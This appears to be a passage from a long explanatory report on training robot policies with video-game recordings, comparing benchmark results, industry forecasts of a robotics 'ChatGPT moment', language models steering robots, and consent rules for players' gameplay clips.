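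The best scores are also close to the maximum. The model in *NF-VLA* (2026) completed 1,967 of the 2,000 attempts (98%) in November 2026. A policy that scores about 90% after game training is not among the best, but its score can still show whether the games helped.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on 90 of LIBERO's tasks before teaching them ten others, and found that this basic pre-training could make the later learning worse. If recordings of the same simulated arm can hinder later learning, researchers can't assume that recordings of Minecraft will help.

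### Games instead of robot data

Choi and colleagues, from the company MAUM.AI and two universities, tested a model with no robot pre-training. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of screen, keyboard and mouse activity in one month. DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people a year to collect. The researchers used 259 hours of the recordings, from 20 commercial games including shooters, Minecraft and a truck simulator.

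They started with a vision-language model of one billion parameters and trained one version on these recordings. Another version also trained on 1,055 hours of YouTube videos of the same games, with action labels from an inverse dynamics model. It went through the YouTube videos once, then through the human recordings three times, as the first version did. The researchers fine-tuned both versions, and a baseline that had skipped the games, on LIBERO's demonstrations:

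| LIBERO group | No games | Human recordings | Human recordings and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 94.4% | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Object | 97.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Goal | 93.6% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| Long | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| All | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |

With human recordings, failures fell from 304 to 68 in 2,000 attempts. The resulting 96.6% success rate is only half a point below that of OpenVLA-OFT, a model seven times as large that was trained on robot data and fine-tuned in almost the same way.

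However, most of the improvement came from the Long tasks, which account for 197 of the 236 failures avoided. Training on games may have helped the model learn to carry out long sequences of actions. But the baseline had never produced actions before fine-tuning, and its training error barely fell for roughly the first thousand steps, so it may have needed more than the 15,000 steps it got. Fine-tuning the baseline for longer would help separate these explanations, but the published results don't include such a run.

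The gains elsewhere were smaller. On Meta-World, another set of simulated arm tasks, average success rose from about 20% to 25%. A real arm trained on 208 demonstrations of putting a blue cube in a white box succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts without game training and 24 of 30 with either kind. With so few attempts, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −12 to +32 percentage points.

The researchers also tested navigation, the skill closest to General Intuition's office test. In CANVAS, a simulated robot follows instructions, some of them misleading, through places such as an office, an orchard and a street. The version trained on human recordings reached its goal in 113 of 150 trials, the same as the baseline. Adding the YouTube videos raised this to 125. The 95% range for that gain of eight percentage points is roughly −1 to +17, so it could be due to chance. Ten of the twelve additional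 successes came from misleading instructions in two settings, with 15 trials each.

### Why didn't automatic labels help the arm?

The version with YouTube videos had all the training of the other game-trained version and more, but it failed on LIBERO more than twice as often (156 times versus 68). On the Spatial tasks, it did worse than the model with no game training. *VLAFlow* (2026) calls this negative transfer when it happens after pre-training on robot data.

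Choi and colleagues think handling objects depends more on precise human examples than on the amount and variety of data, whereas navigation depends more on planning. An automatic label may get the direction of a mouse movement right but its size wrong. In Battlefield 6, a game the labelling model had not trained on, its estimates of mouse movements were off by a factor of more than three until the researchers gave it a sample of the player's real inputs, which YouTube videos don't include. In games it had trained on, the error averaged about 20% to 30%, but players choose their own mouse sensitivity.

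A policy trained on these labels can still learn to turn towards an open path. If it turns too little, the next camera image shows the path still off to one side, and it can turn again. An arm has less room for error, because a gripper that stops two centimetres short may knock the bowl over. Fine-tuning on accurate robot data should correct some of this imprecision, but evidently did not correct all of it.

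The labels may also have been worse than the D2E results suggest. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the public version of the labelling model on six games. They divided the recordings into 50-millisecond intervals and counted only those in which the player pressed or released a key or mouse button, or the model predicted that they had. The model got 16% of the keyboard events and 26% of the mouse-button events exactly right. When they also counted intervals in which nothing happened, the scores rose to 70% and 96%. Choi and colleagues reported averages of 73% and 96%, although their written definition leaves out empty intervals. Shan and colleagues don't claim to know which method Choi and colleagues used.

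Label quality is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the YouTube videos also had lower resolution and came from different players. A cleaner test would train two models on the same 259 hours, one with the true labels and one with automatic labels.

### Adding games to robot data

The model in *InternVLA-A1.5* (2026) had already trained on 1.2 million robot episodes. Shan and colleagues tested whether training on games could still improve it, using 223 hours of human gameplay recordings from the D2E project, covering 20 games.

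Each training example gives the model up to one second of play. The model predicts the player's key presses and mouse movements over the next second. It also produces a short summary of the predicted future, which a separate video model uses to predict the next second of video. The researchers kept the true future actions out of the summary, since a robot would not have them. After 12,400 training updates, they switched the model back to robot controls and fine-tuned it on each LIBERO group for 20,000 updates. The comparison model received only the fine-tuning.

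| LIBERO group | Successes without games | Successes with games | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 417 of 500 | 463 of 500 | +46 |
| Object | 460 of 500 | 494 of 500 | +34 |
| Goal | 442 of 500 | 443 of 500 | +1 |
| Long | 399 of 500 | 411 of 500 | +12 |
| All | 1,718 of 2,000 | 1,811 of 2,000 | +93 |

Failures fell by about a third, from 282 to 189 out of 2,000 attempts. Luck in the individual attempts is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% range for the gain in success rate is 2.7 to 6.6 percentage points. But that range leaves out differences between training runs, which Shan and colleagues couldn't measure because they trained each policy only once.

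Those differences may be large. The game-trained model improved on 24 tasks, got worse on ten and stayed the same on six. It put two mugs on the correct plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but its successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24. Several training runs of each version would show whether game training causes these changes or they happen without it.

The extra training also makes it hard to attribute the benefit to games. The model trained on about 1.6 million examples in the game stage (12,400 updates of 128), compared with 640,000 in each fine-tuning run (20,000 updates of 32). Additional training of any kind might have produced some of the benefit. For example, the model may have become better at predicting pictures, which it could have learned from ordinary video.

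Giving the comparison model 12,400 more updates on robot recordings would show whether training on games helps more than extra training on robot data. Repeating the game stage with the players' actions shuffled would show whether the action labels mattered. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate these causes. The D2E comparison has the same weakness, although its YouTube version shows that more training doesn't always help.

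The two experiments used overlapping recordings and the same benchmark, but the largest gains were on different tasks. Success on the Long tasks rose by 39 points in D2E but by only two in Shan and colleagues' experiment, where the Spatial tasks improved most. Game training seems more likely to help with whatever the starting model would still do poorly after fine-tuning than to teach one general skill, which should have produced more similar gains.

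### A game designed for robots

In *From Gameplay to Policy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a virtual-reality cooking game that resembles a robot's work. Players pick up ingredients, pour liquids and use tools such as ladles with their bare hands, while the game records the position of 26 joints in each hand. The researchers collected ten hours of play.

The Game2Policy method trains a small network to predict from an image where a hand would take hold of an object and where the hand would move next, rather than to copy the players' movements. The robot's policy receives these predictions as extra inputs and learns how to use them from the robot's own demonstrations. This suits the second premise well, because a good place to grip a bottle depends more on the bottle than on the hand.

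The researchers tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a simple gripper in place of a hand. They provided ten teleoperated demonstrations of each task. To check whether the game training mattered, they also tested the same design without it, so the extra network learned only from the robot's demonstrations.

| Task | Ordinary policy | Extra network without game training | Extra network with game training |
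|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pouring | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Using a tool | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | 30 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

The extra network didn't help without the game training, so the improvement must have come from that training. The 95% range for the gain from 28 to 41 successes is about 4 to 39 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. The experiment doesn't show that a game is the best source for this training, since the network might have learned as much from videos of people cooking. Li and colleagues found that hand tracking was more reliable in their game than in a well-known set of kitchen videos, but they didn't train a robot on the videos for comparison.

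They also tried three kinds of policy on three LIBERO tasks, with three training runs of each. With five demonstrations per task, game training raised average success by 10 points, to 74.7%. With 50 demonstrations, it added only 4.3 points. Five demonstrations plus game training did almost as well as 50 demonstrations without it, which scored 76.5%. If a demonstration takes 30 seconds, the game saved about 23 minutes of recording per task, which is useful but far from the hundreds of thousands of hours General Intuition hopes to save.

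### Which robot jobs benefit most?

| Experiment | Game | Robot's job | Success without games | Success with games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Commercial games, human recordings | Navigation in simulation | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Choi and colleagues | Same, plus YouTube videos | Navigation in simulation | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Choi and colleagues | Commercial games, human recordings | Simulated arm | 84.8% | 96.6% |
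| Shan and colleagues | Commercial games, human recordings | Simulated arm | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Cooking game played by hand | Real humanoid | 46.7% | 68.3% |

If the argument for transfer is right, commercial games should help most with navigation, because walking through a game resembles steering a robot. D2E instead reports larger gains in manipulation, but the baseline had more room to improve there. It failed almost half of the Long tasks in LIBERO, the manipulation benchmark, while it already succeeded in every office trial in CANVAS, the navigation benchmark. The percentages therefore can't show whether navigation or manipulation has more in common with games.

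Other research suggests that virtual training can work very well for navigation. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025), Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues trained two versions of the same policy design, one in a simulator and one on real-world data, then tested both on a wheeled robot. The simulator-trained version's success rate was 31 points higher. They attribute this partly to letting the policy learn from the results of its own actions, which isn't possible with recordings of other people's play.

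For handling objects, the best evidence from a real robot comes from the game most similar to the robot's task. *RoboCade* (2025) goes further by having people control real robots remotely through a game-like interface, so the recordings include real objects and friction. Adding this data improved success in unfamiliar arrangements by 48% on a bottle-scanning task and 36% on a packing task. But collecting such data requires robots, and even Li and colleagues' game requires people to play something new, whereas Medal's clips already exist.

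### Would a much larger archive help more?

By a rough estimate, Medal holds about 32 million hours of clips, which would make its archive more than 120,000 times the size of the human recordings used in D2E. A small benefit from a few hundred hours doesn't necessarily mean that millions of hours would produce a large one.

Some evidence from games supports this. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an open model that trained on more than 8,300 hours of play and can compete with people in several 3D games. In a simple test problem, more data and a deeper network together made the policy rely more on the true causes of actions. That could reduce mistakes like learning to brake only when a brake light is on. But the study measured game playing, and a policy can keep improving at games after it stops gaining anything useful for robots.

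None of the robot experiments tested increasing amounts of accurately labelled gameplay, so they can't show whether the gains keep growing with more data. D2E came closest when it added 1,055 hours of automatically labelled gameplay, which improved navigation but made the robot arm perform worse. Medal's labels should be more accurate, but if they leave out how far a player turned, more clips might also help navigation more than arm control.

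The benefit may also depend on how much robot data the customer already has. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior Models* (2026) reports that pre-training on actions inferred from video helped when the target robot had little data, but helped less as that data grew. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with games. This pattern favors a small company with a new robot and a few demonstrations. A manufacturer with thousands of hours of its own recordings might gain very little, however large General Intuition's archive is.

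Standard LIBERO scores also barely measure the generalization that General Intuition wants to sell. Game training could make a policy better at repeating its demonstrations and still leave it reaching for a bottle that isn't there. A much better test would be to compare policies with and without game training on Zhou and colleagues' altered tasks.

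## Is robotics reaching its ChatGPT moment?

People who predict a ChatGPT moment for robots can mean any of four things: one model handles many tasks and robot bodies, people can give it a new job without retraining it, robots become reliable enough for paid work, or the public uses robots as widely as it uses ChatGPT. One of these can happen years before another. For example, a model might fold shirts on almost any robot arm but drop one in five. Many factory robots rarely fail but can do only one job.

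By December 2026, one model could control several kinds of robot arm, and the newest models could learn simple tasks from a single demonstration. Robots had become reliable enough for a few paid jobs, but wide public use had not begun.

Predictions of a ChatGPT moment for robotics have been premature before. In November 2023, Peter Chen, chief executive of the warehouse-robot company Covariant, wrote in a TechCrunch column that a "GPT moment" for robotics was near. Four months later, his company launched RFM-1, a model trained on recordings from its warehouse robots. OODA Loop's *Covariant is building ChatGPT for robots* quotes Chen's hope that it would "power the billions of robots to come", in farms, factories and homes. At the time, Covariant's software mostly ran robot arms doing warehouse jobs such as picking items out of bins. The billions of robots didn't appear, and in August 2024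 Amazon hired Chen, his co-founders and about a quarter of the staff, and licensed the company's models. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Covariant's history is a good reason to give results more weight than predicted dates.

### One model for many tasks and bodies

The clearest evidence comes from π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, like the company's earlier models, and has about five billion parameters. Physical Intelligence trained it on recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people, and material from the web. The robot recordings include failed and clumsy attempts, many by the company's earlier models. Developers often discard these because a model trained on them may copy the mistakes.

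Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, explain how they made the bad recordings useful. They label each attempt with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes the robot made. If C stands for these labels together with the instruction, the policy learns

π(Aₜ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, Cₜ)

This is the probability of a chunk of actions, given recent observations and the kind of performance the prompt specifies. A sloppy attempt at peeling a courgette teaches the model what a quality of 2 looks like. When the robot works, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only 15% of the recordings of that task beat. The researchers also trained one version without the labels and another without the robots' own attempts. Both did worse on all four tasks compared, mainly because they completed fewer tasks per hour. General Intuition could label its clips of crashes and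 missed jumps in the same way, so that its model learns from them without repeating them.

The prompt can also include a picture of the near future. A separate model with 14 billion parameters takes the current camera images and an instruction such as "open the fridge door", then generates a picture of the scene with the door open. π0.7 must then find the movements that lead from the current view to that picture. This is close to what an inverse dynamics model does and is easier than choosing movements from words alone. The software generates a new picture at least every four seconds.

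The company tested whether a skill could move between robots by having π0.7 fold laundry with two heavy industrial UR5e arms. All the model's folding recordings came from other robots, and the T-shirt recordings came from a much smaller pair of arms. The big arms stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, so they have to fold a shirt with different movements. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model folded laundry consistently and matched the success rate of expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely. The operators had recorded folding on the small arms and were trying the big ones for the first time.

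This is strong evidence of transfer, but the experts were new to that machine, so matching them doesn't necessarily mean the model folds well. The test was zero-shot only for the combination of task and robot, because the model had already trained on other jobs with the big arms and on folding with the small ones. Every arm in the experiments had a simple two-fingered gripper, so the results don't show whether the skill would carry over to a five-fingered hand.

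Other companies are trying to build models that work on a wider range of robot bodies. Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that investors value at more than $14 billion, wants one model to run four-legged robots, humanoids, arms and forklifts. Abhinav Gupta, its co-founder and president, told The Next Web that no single task or machine produces enough data for a general model, so Skild combines whatever data it can get. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind model from July 2026 that controls a humanoid's whole body, including its legs, and adapts to a new robot in a few hours.

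### Can people give a robot a new job without retraining it?

GPT-3 impressed researchers in 2020 partly because it could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, an ability called in-context learning. General Intuition's office robot was not a GPT-3 moment by that standard, because engineers had to fine-tune the model before the robot could walk around.

π0.7 comes part of the way. The researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a job for which they had recorded no demonstrations. After a few false starts it did part of the job. When a person talked it through the steps, it did much better. The company later used those spoken instructions to fine-tune a second model that gives the robot its next step, and the robot could then do the job alone. Nobody had to move the arms by remote control at any point. When the researchers searched the training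 data for air fryers, they found only two of their own recordings, in which a robot closed one, and some material from the public DROID dataset.

Chris Paxton, a roboticist who co-hosts the RoboPapers podcast, thinks spoken instructions are the wrong way to teach a robot. "Put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026), Paxton argues that showing the model one video demonstration would describe the job far more precisely. People with no robotics training could then use robots to solve their own problems, which he considers the essence of a GPT moment.

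Several recent results support him. A team led by Edward Johns taught a robot a thousand tasks in one day, with a single demonstration of each. The California company Generalist needed an hour of robot data per task for its April model, GEN-1, but Paxton says its successor, GEN-1.5, can learn from one example. The example can come from a simulation, another robot or a person. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Generalist's chief executive, writes that GEN-1.5 learns simple jobs such as folding laundry and sorting objects in seconds. Skild has found that its model, S1, gets better at learning from demonstrations as the company scales it up.

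Paxton also points out that GPT-3 learned to use examples in its prompt without specific training, whereas developers of robot models often have to train this ability deliberately. General Intuition's model could in principle learn it too, by training on clips that are each preceded by a clip of another player doing the same thing, but the company has not shown this ability on a robot.

Most customers still have to retrain a model for their own robots. Physical Intelligence opened a beta service in October 2026 that lets them do this by uploading recordings and fine-tuning a model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that one customer, Almond, spent four days on this before its two-armed robot could remove rough edges from metal parts. Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, admitted in August that its robots needed retraining for every new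 task, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from…* (2026).

### Are the robots reliable enough for work?

Generalist has some of the highest success rates. People wear inexpensive recording devices while they go about ordinary activities, and the company trains its base model on half a million hours of these recordings. The base model has seen no robots at all. When engineers fine-tune it for a job, it has to learn the robot's body and the task at the same time, from about an hour of data. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) gives these averages:

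| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | 19% |
| GEN-0, from late 2025 | 64% |
| GEN-1, from April 2026 | 99% |

The 19% matters because it shows how badly the robots do without pre-training. General Intuition has not published that comparison for its own robot. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to attribute to any one cause, because GEN-1 trained with more data and computing power than GEN-0 but also improved through reinforcement learning, human guidance, and better ways of running the model. GEN-1 is also faster, assembling a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 both took about 34.

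GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. At a 99% success rate, the chance of 1,800 straight successes would be about one in 70 million (0.99¹⁸⁰⁰). So either packing blocks is much more reliable than the average task, or the count includes attempts in which the robot fumbled and tried again. Either would be useful in a factory. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some jobs need a success rate above 99%.

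Google DeepMind has tested its newest model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on working production lines. It released the model on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Another model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The company has not said how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked.

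Whether 96% is good enough depends on what counts as one success. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and each container holds ten, only about 66% of the containers would be completely right (0.96¹⁰). At 99% per bracket, the figure would be 90%, and at 99.9% it would be 99%. A mistake does little harm if the robot notices it and picks up another bracket, but much more if the wrong part reaches the car.

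The robot also needed preparation for this job. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) quotes Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apollo's maker Apptronik, who says the model improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and got only slightly worse when it moved to the real line. That is quick for factory automation, but people can use ChatGPT for a new task by typing a request, without weeks of further training.

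On less familiar jobs, the same model can be much less reliable. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from zero for the earlier model. It moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from zero. Small differences between tasks can greatly affect the success rate. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that July's model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in during only 36%, probably because it first had to line the bulb up with the socket.

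Skild's evidence is commercial. Its software runs hundreds of robots, including some that help assemble computing equipment at Nvidia's factory in Houston, and the company earned about $30 million in less than six months of 2025. Customers presumably find the robots useful, since they keep paying for them, but revenue doesn't show how often the robots fail or need a person to step in.

A robot that sometimes needs help can still be worth buying. If a robot packs one parcel a minute and needs a minute of remote help once every 100 parcels, one operator could look after dozens of such robots. If it needed help with every fifth parcel, the operator could manage at most five. Two of Physical Intelligence's partners, Weave Robotics and Ultra, already have people intervene when their robots get stuck. Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses near San Francisco, and Ultra's pack customers' orders.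 General models are therefore reliable enough to use for a few repetitive jobs, but nobody has shown comparable reliability across hundreds of jobs.

### Could a general language model control the robot?

All these companies train special models for robots, but in September 2026 it began to look as though they might not have to. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that people use for writing, programming and operating a computer, and an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with a set of paintbrushes. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Astra produced an impressive painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations.

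机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had no special training for robots. The model sets the gripper's target position, and ordinary software works out the angle of each joint. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. In another experiment, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University gave it a video of a person doing a new task, and it copied the task with a robot arm on the first try, which is very close to what Paxton was hoping for.

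Within two months, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a pair of real arms, giving each model 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a crumpled T-shirt, neither of which any model had managed before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 attempts.

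Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote while practising. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. Because the robot was simulated, the test also didn't measure how well the model handles real friction and worn joints. But the model adapted to new tasks without retraining, after five practice attempts at each.

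Language models may already be the best robot policies. Playground, a company that compares policies across many benchmarks, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that its measure of the best policy rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. The measure uses odds, so going from a 50% success rate to 90%, for example, is a ninefold rise. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks on which the best policy available succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from 25% in August to 43% three months later. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

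Speed and cost are the main obstacles. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's legs at 50 commands a second, but it lasted only five seconds because it couldn't respond fast enough. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested the model on a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5. At that rate, doing such a job 500 times a day would cost $2,500, while a worker paid $25 an hour would cost $200 for an eight-hour shift.

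One way to reduce the cost is to have the language model write a program for the job once, which can then run thousands of times cheaply. The language model could also supervise a smaller policy, much as one Gemini model supervises another at Mercedes-Benz. Toropov suggests combining code from a language model with a trained policy for the movements.

General Intuition's action model would fit such an arrangement well. The company says its small policies run in real time, and the office robot had to react to people walking past. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels a metre on an outdated image if it waits two seconds for an answer. A language model could choose the destination while an action model steered around the chairs. That role would be narrower than the one de Witte has in mind for a universal base model, and it could shrink further if language models get faster.

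### When do people expect the moment to come?

Gupta thinks robotics' ChatGPT moment has started. He told The Next Web in August that it would happen over the next year to year and a half, but not overnight, because a company has to install robots one at a time, while millions of people can open a website. He expects robots to fill factories and warehouses first, then places such as airports and shopping centres, and finally homes.

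His reasoning about installation is convincing, but it makes his date look optimistic. If Skild had 500 robots at work and doubled that number every six months, it would have 4,000 after a year and a half. Other companies would add more, but it would take much longer for every factory and warehouse to have "lots of robots", as he puts it.

The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* places robotics at an earlier stage, that of OpenAI's 2019 model, which could write fluent paragraphs but was too unreliable for most practical uses. According to the newsletter, robots struggle with many simple jobs, such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Although π0.7 can slice a courgette, the best language model fails more than half of XDOF's attempts. The comparison with GPT-2 is therefore fair for a robot expected to do any task, but too pessimistic for one that assembles the same box all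 day.

Wang has changed his mind most visibly. In July 2026, he thought the moment could come within two to three years at the earliest, according to TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026). In August he kept that estimate but added that it might take five or even ten. By October he expected it in one or two years, and China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) quotes him as saying his biggest mistake had been "not believing in AI enough". He revised his estimate because of GPT-6, which Unitree had tried on all kinds of robots with good results. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* reports that he hopes GPT-7 will do even more.

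Unlike most forecasters, Wang has said what would count as a ChatGPT moment for robotics. A robot should complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings when told what to do by voice or text. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of that, with 61% in new simulated rooms, and it had already practised each task. The gap is small enough that his forecast seems plausible for simple jobs. But a robot that met his standard could still fail at one task in five, which few factories would accept. Unitree has held back from large-scale use in factories because its robots aren't yet efficient or versatile enough.

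Homes will probably take longer still. Reuters' *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) reports that another company head expects humanoids to do most general tasks from spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but to take much longer to become useful around the house. Playground projects that, if progress since September continues, the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 each. That projection is based on only three months of progress, during which two unusually strong language models came out.

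Much of the disagreement arises because Gupta, Paxton and Wang are predicting different things. Gupta's prediction is about how many robots are at work, Paxton's is about who can teach one, and Wang's is about whether a robot can cope with unfamiliar places. All three could be right before people can get a robot that does household chores such as ironing.

### How do these methods compare with General Intuition's?

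| Developer or model | Main training data | Jobs shown | New data for a job or robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Intuition | Recordings of people playing games | Steering a four-legged robot around an office | Eight minutes from the real world | No success rate |
| π0.7 | Many robots, videos of people, web data | Laundry, espresso, box assembly | No folding data for the industrial arms | Matched experts' first attempts |
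| GEN-1 | Half a million hours from wearable devices | Packing, folding, sorting car parts | One hour of robot data per job | 99% on average |
| Skild AI | Videos of people, simulation, some robot data | Factory and warehouse work | A small amount of robot data | Hundreds of robots at work |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | General web data plus robot recordings | Over 200 tasks, including car parts | A few weeks of further training for Mercedes-Benz | 96% on the car parts |
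| GPT-6.2 Astra | General data, mostly text and images | Simulated humanoid, real arms | Five practice attempts per task in simulation | 61% in simulation, 41% on real arms |

General Intuition spent the least time recording robot data, apart from the tests that used none. But its eight minutes for steering can't be compared directly with an hour for folding a T-shirt, because the locomotion controller did much of the office robot's work, while GEN-1 had to learn how cloth behaves in a gripper. General Intuition is the only robot company in the table with neither a success rate nor a fleet doing paid work. Its rivals have mostly shown robots handling objects, so nobody has published a direct comparison of how well the robots move around, which is General Intuition's strongest area.

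### Will robot makers still need huge datasets?

De Witte expects that collecting huge robot datasets will become largely unnecessary, because he thinks games can teach the skills all robots share, leaving only the details of each machine to learn. *Startup aims to revolutionize robotics with foundation models for AI* summarises his view as a preference for high-quality data over large, specialised collections for individual robots. Vinod Khosla invested in the same idea but was less sure which data would prove most valuable.

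For a company that buys a model, the claim already looks mostly right. The maker of a new robot arm can start with GEN-1 and an hour of recordings, or try a language model with no recordings, without needing the 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence collected for π0. But neither option depends on games, so a customer could get the benefit de Witte describes from one of his competitors.

Among the companies that build the models, Generalist avoided the need for a huge robot dataset by collecting half a million hours of recordings from people with wearable devices, who don't each need a robot. A thousand people recording eight hours a day would finish in about 63 working days. At $25 an hour, their wages would come to $12.5 million, about 4% of the $320 million that General Intuition raised in its second round. Medal's archive already exists and may be about 64 times as large, if the rough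 estimate of 32 million hours is correct. But the wearable recordings show real hands on real objects, which games leave out. A well-funded rival can afford real-world data on this scale, which weakens the case for using games as a substitute.

Robot data is also still useful once a good base model exists. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's laundry recordings to the pre-training of an earlier model, π0.6, human interventions fell by half and repeated failures to grasp an item fell by 42%. Gupta has built Skild's strategy on this effect. He expects the company with the most robots at work to collect the best data, improve its model and sell more robots. He also doubts that a model can learn a skill only by watching, since nobody becomes Roger Federer by watching videos of him. Skild's model therefore practises in simulation what it has learned from videos. General Intuition's clips are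 better than plain video because they include the player's actions, but a robot would still be learning from someone else's practice with a different body.

If Gupta is right, large robot datasets will still accumulate as a by-product of paid work, and firms that already have robots in factories will own them. General Intuition could take part through its partners, but it would start well behind those firms.

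The best support for de Witte's prediction comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks first or close to first against models trained on large collections of robot recordings. This suggests that much of what a robot needs to know can come from other kinds of data. But Astra learned mostly from text and images. If language models become fast and cheap enough to steer a robot through a crowded office, a robot maker may not need its own huge dataset or Medal's.

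## What rules cover the players' data and the model's uses?

General Intuition gets most of its data from players who were already recording their games to share with friends, whereas Generalist recruits people to wear recording devices. General Intuition can keep using the players' clips only while the players, the law and the game publishers allow it. Sacra's *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat* calls the company's lead "partly a permissions advantage" for this reason. If many players withdrew their clips, General Intuition would have less data to train on.

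### What do Medal's players agree to?

Medal has a setting called AI Research and Development. While it is on, Medal may use a player's uploaded clips and the information attached to them to develop automated systems, according to the company's help page *Opt-Out of AI Training* (updated October 2026). This information includes descriptions of the player's actions and of events such as a goal. The page mentions only uploaded clips, so recordings that stay on the player's computer appear to fall outside the setting.

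To opt out, a player opens Settings, selects Medal AI and turns off the first switch. The choice applies to the player's account on both the desktop app and the website, and Medal promises "no downsides" to opting out.

The setting is probably on by default, because both the help page and Medal's post on General Intuition explain how to turn it off, though neither states the default outright. The default matters a great deal if few people look at their settings. If one in 20 of Medal's 17 million monthly players changed it, about 16 million would share their clips with the setting on by default, but fewer than a million would with it off by default.

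Another gameplay recorder, Insights Gaming, trains models only on footage from players who opt in and rewards them with points they can exchange for gift cards. Players on its free plan can also refuse.

Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site, took the opposite approach by letting Amazon train generative AI on streamers' content by default. *Streamers Are Telling Twitch How Much They Hate That Generative AI Training…* (Parrish, 2026) describes the strong resistance this met in August 2026. *Twitch wants your content for Amazon AI training* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority advised users to opt out. Medal's players may have less to fear from competition, since an action model produces movements, not videos that could replace a streamer's. But they might still object to training by default, as Twitch's streamers did.

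Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, leaving a setting on doesn't count as consent. If Medal's setting is on by default, the company would need another legal basis for using personal data from European players. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights and gives them a right to object. Sacra reports that Medal's privacy policy allows the company to share clips, metadata and derived data for model training. Sacra also describes a joint-controller arrangement, in which companies share legal responsibility for how they handle personal data.

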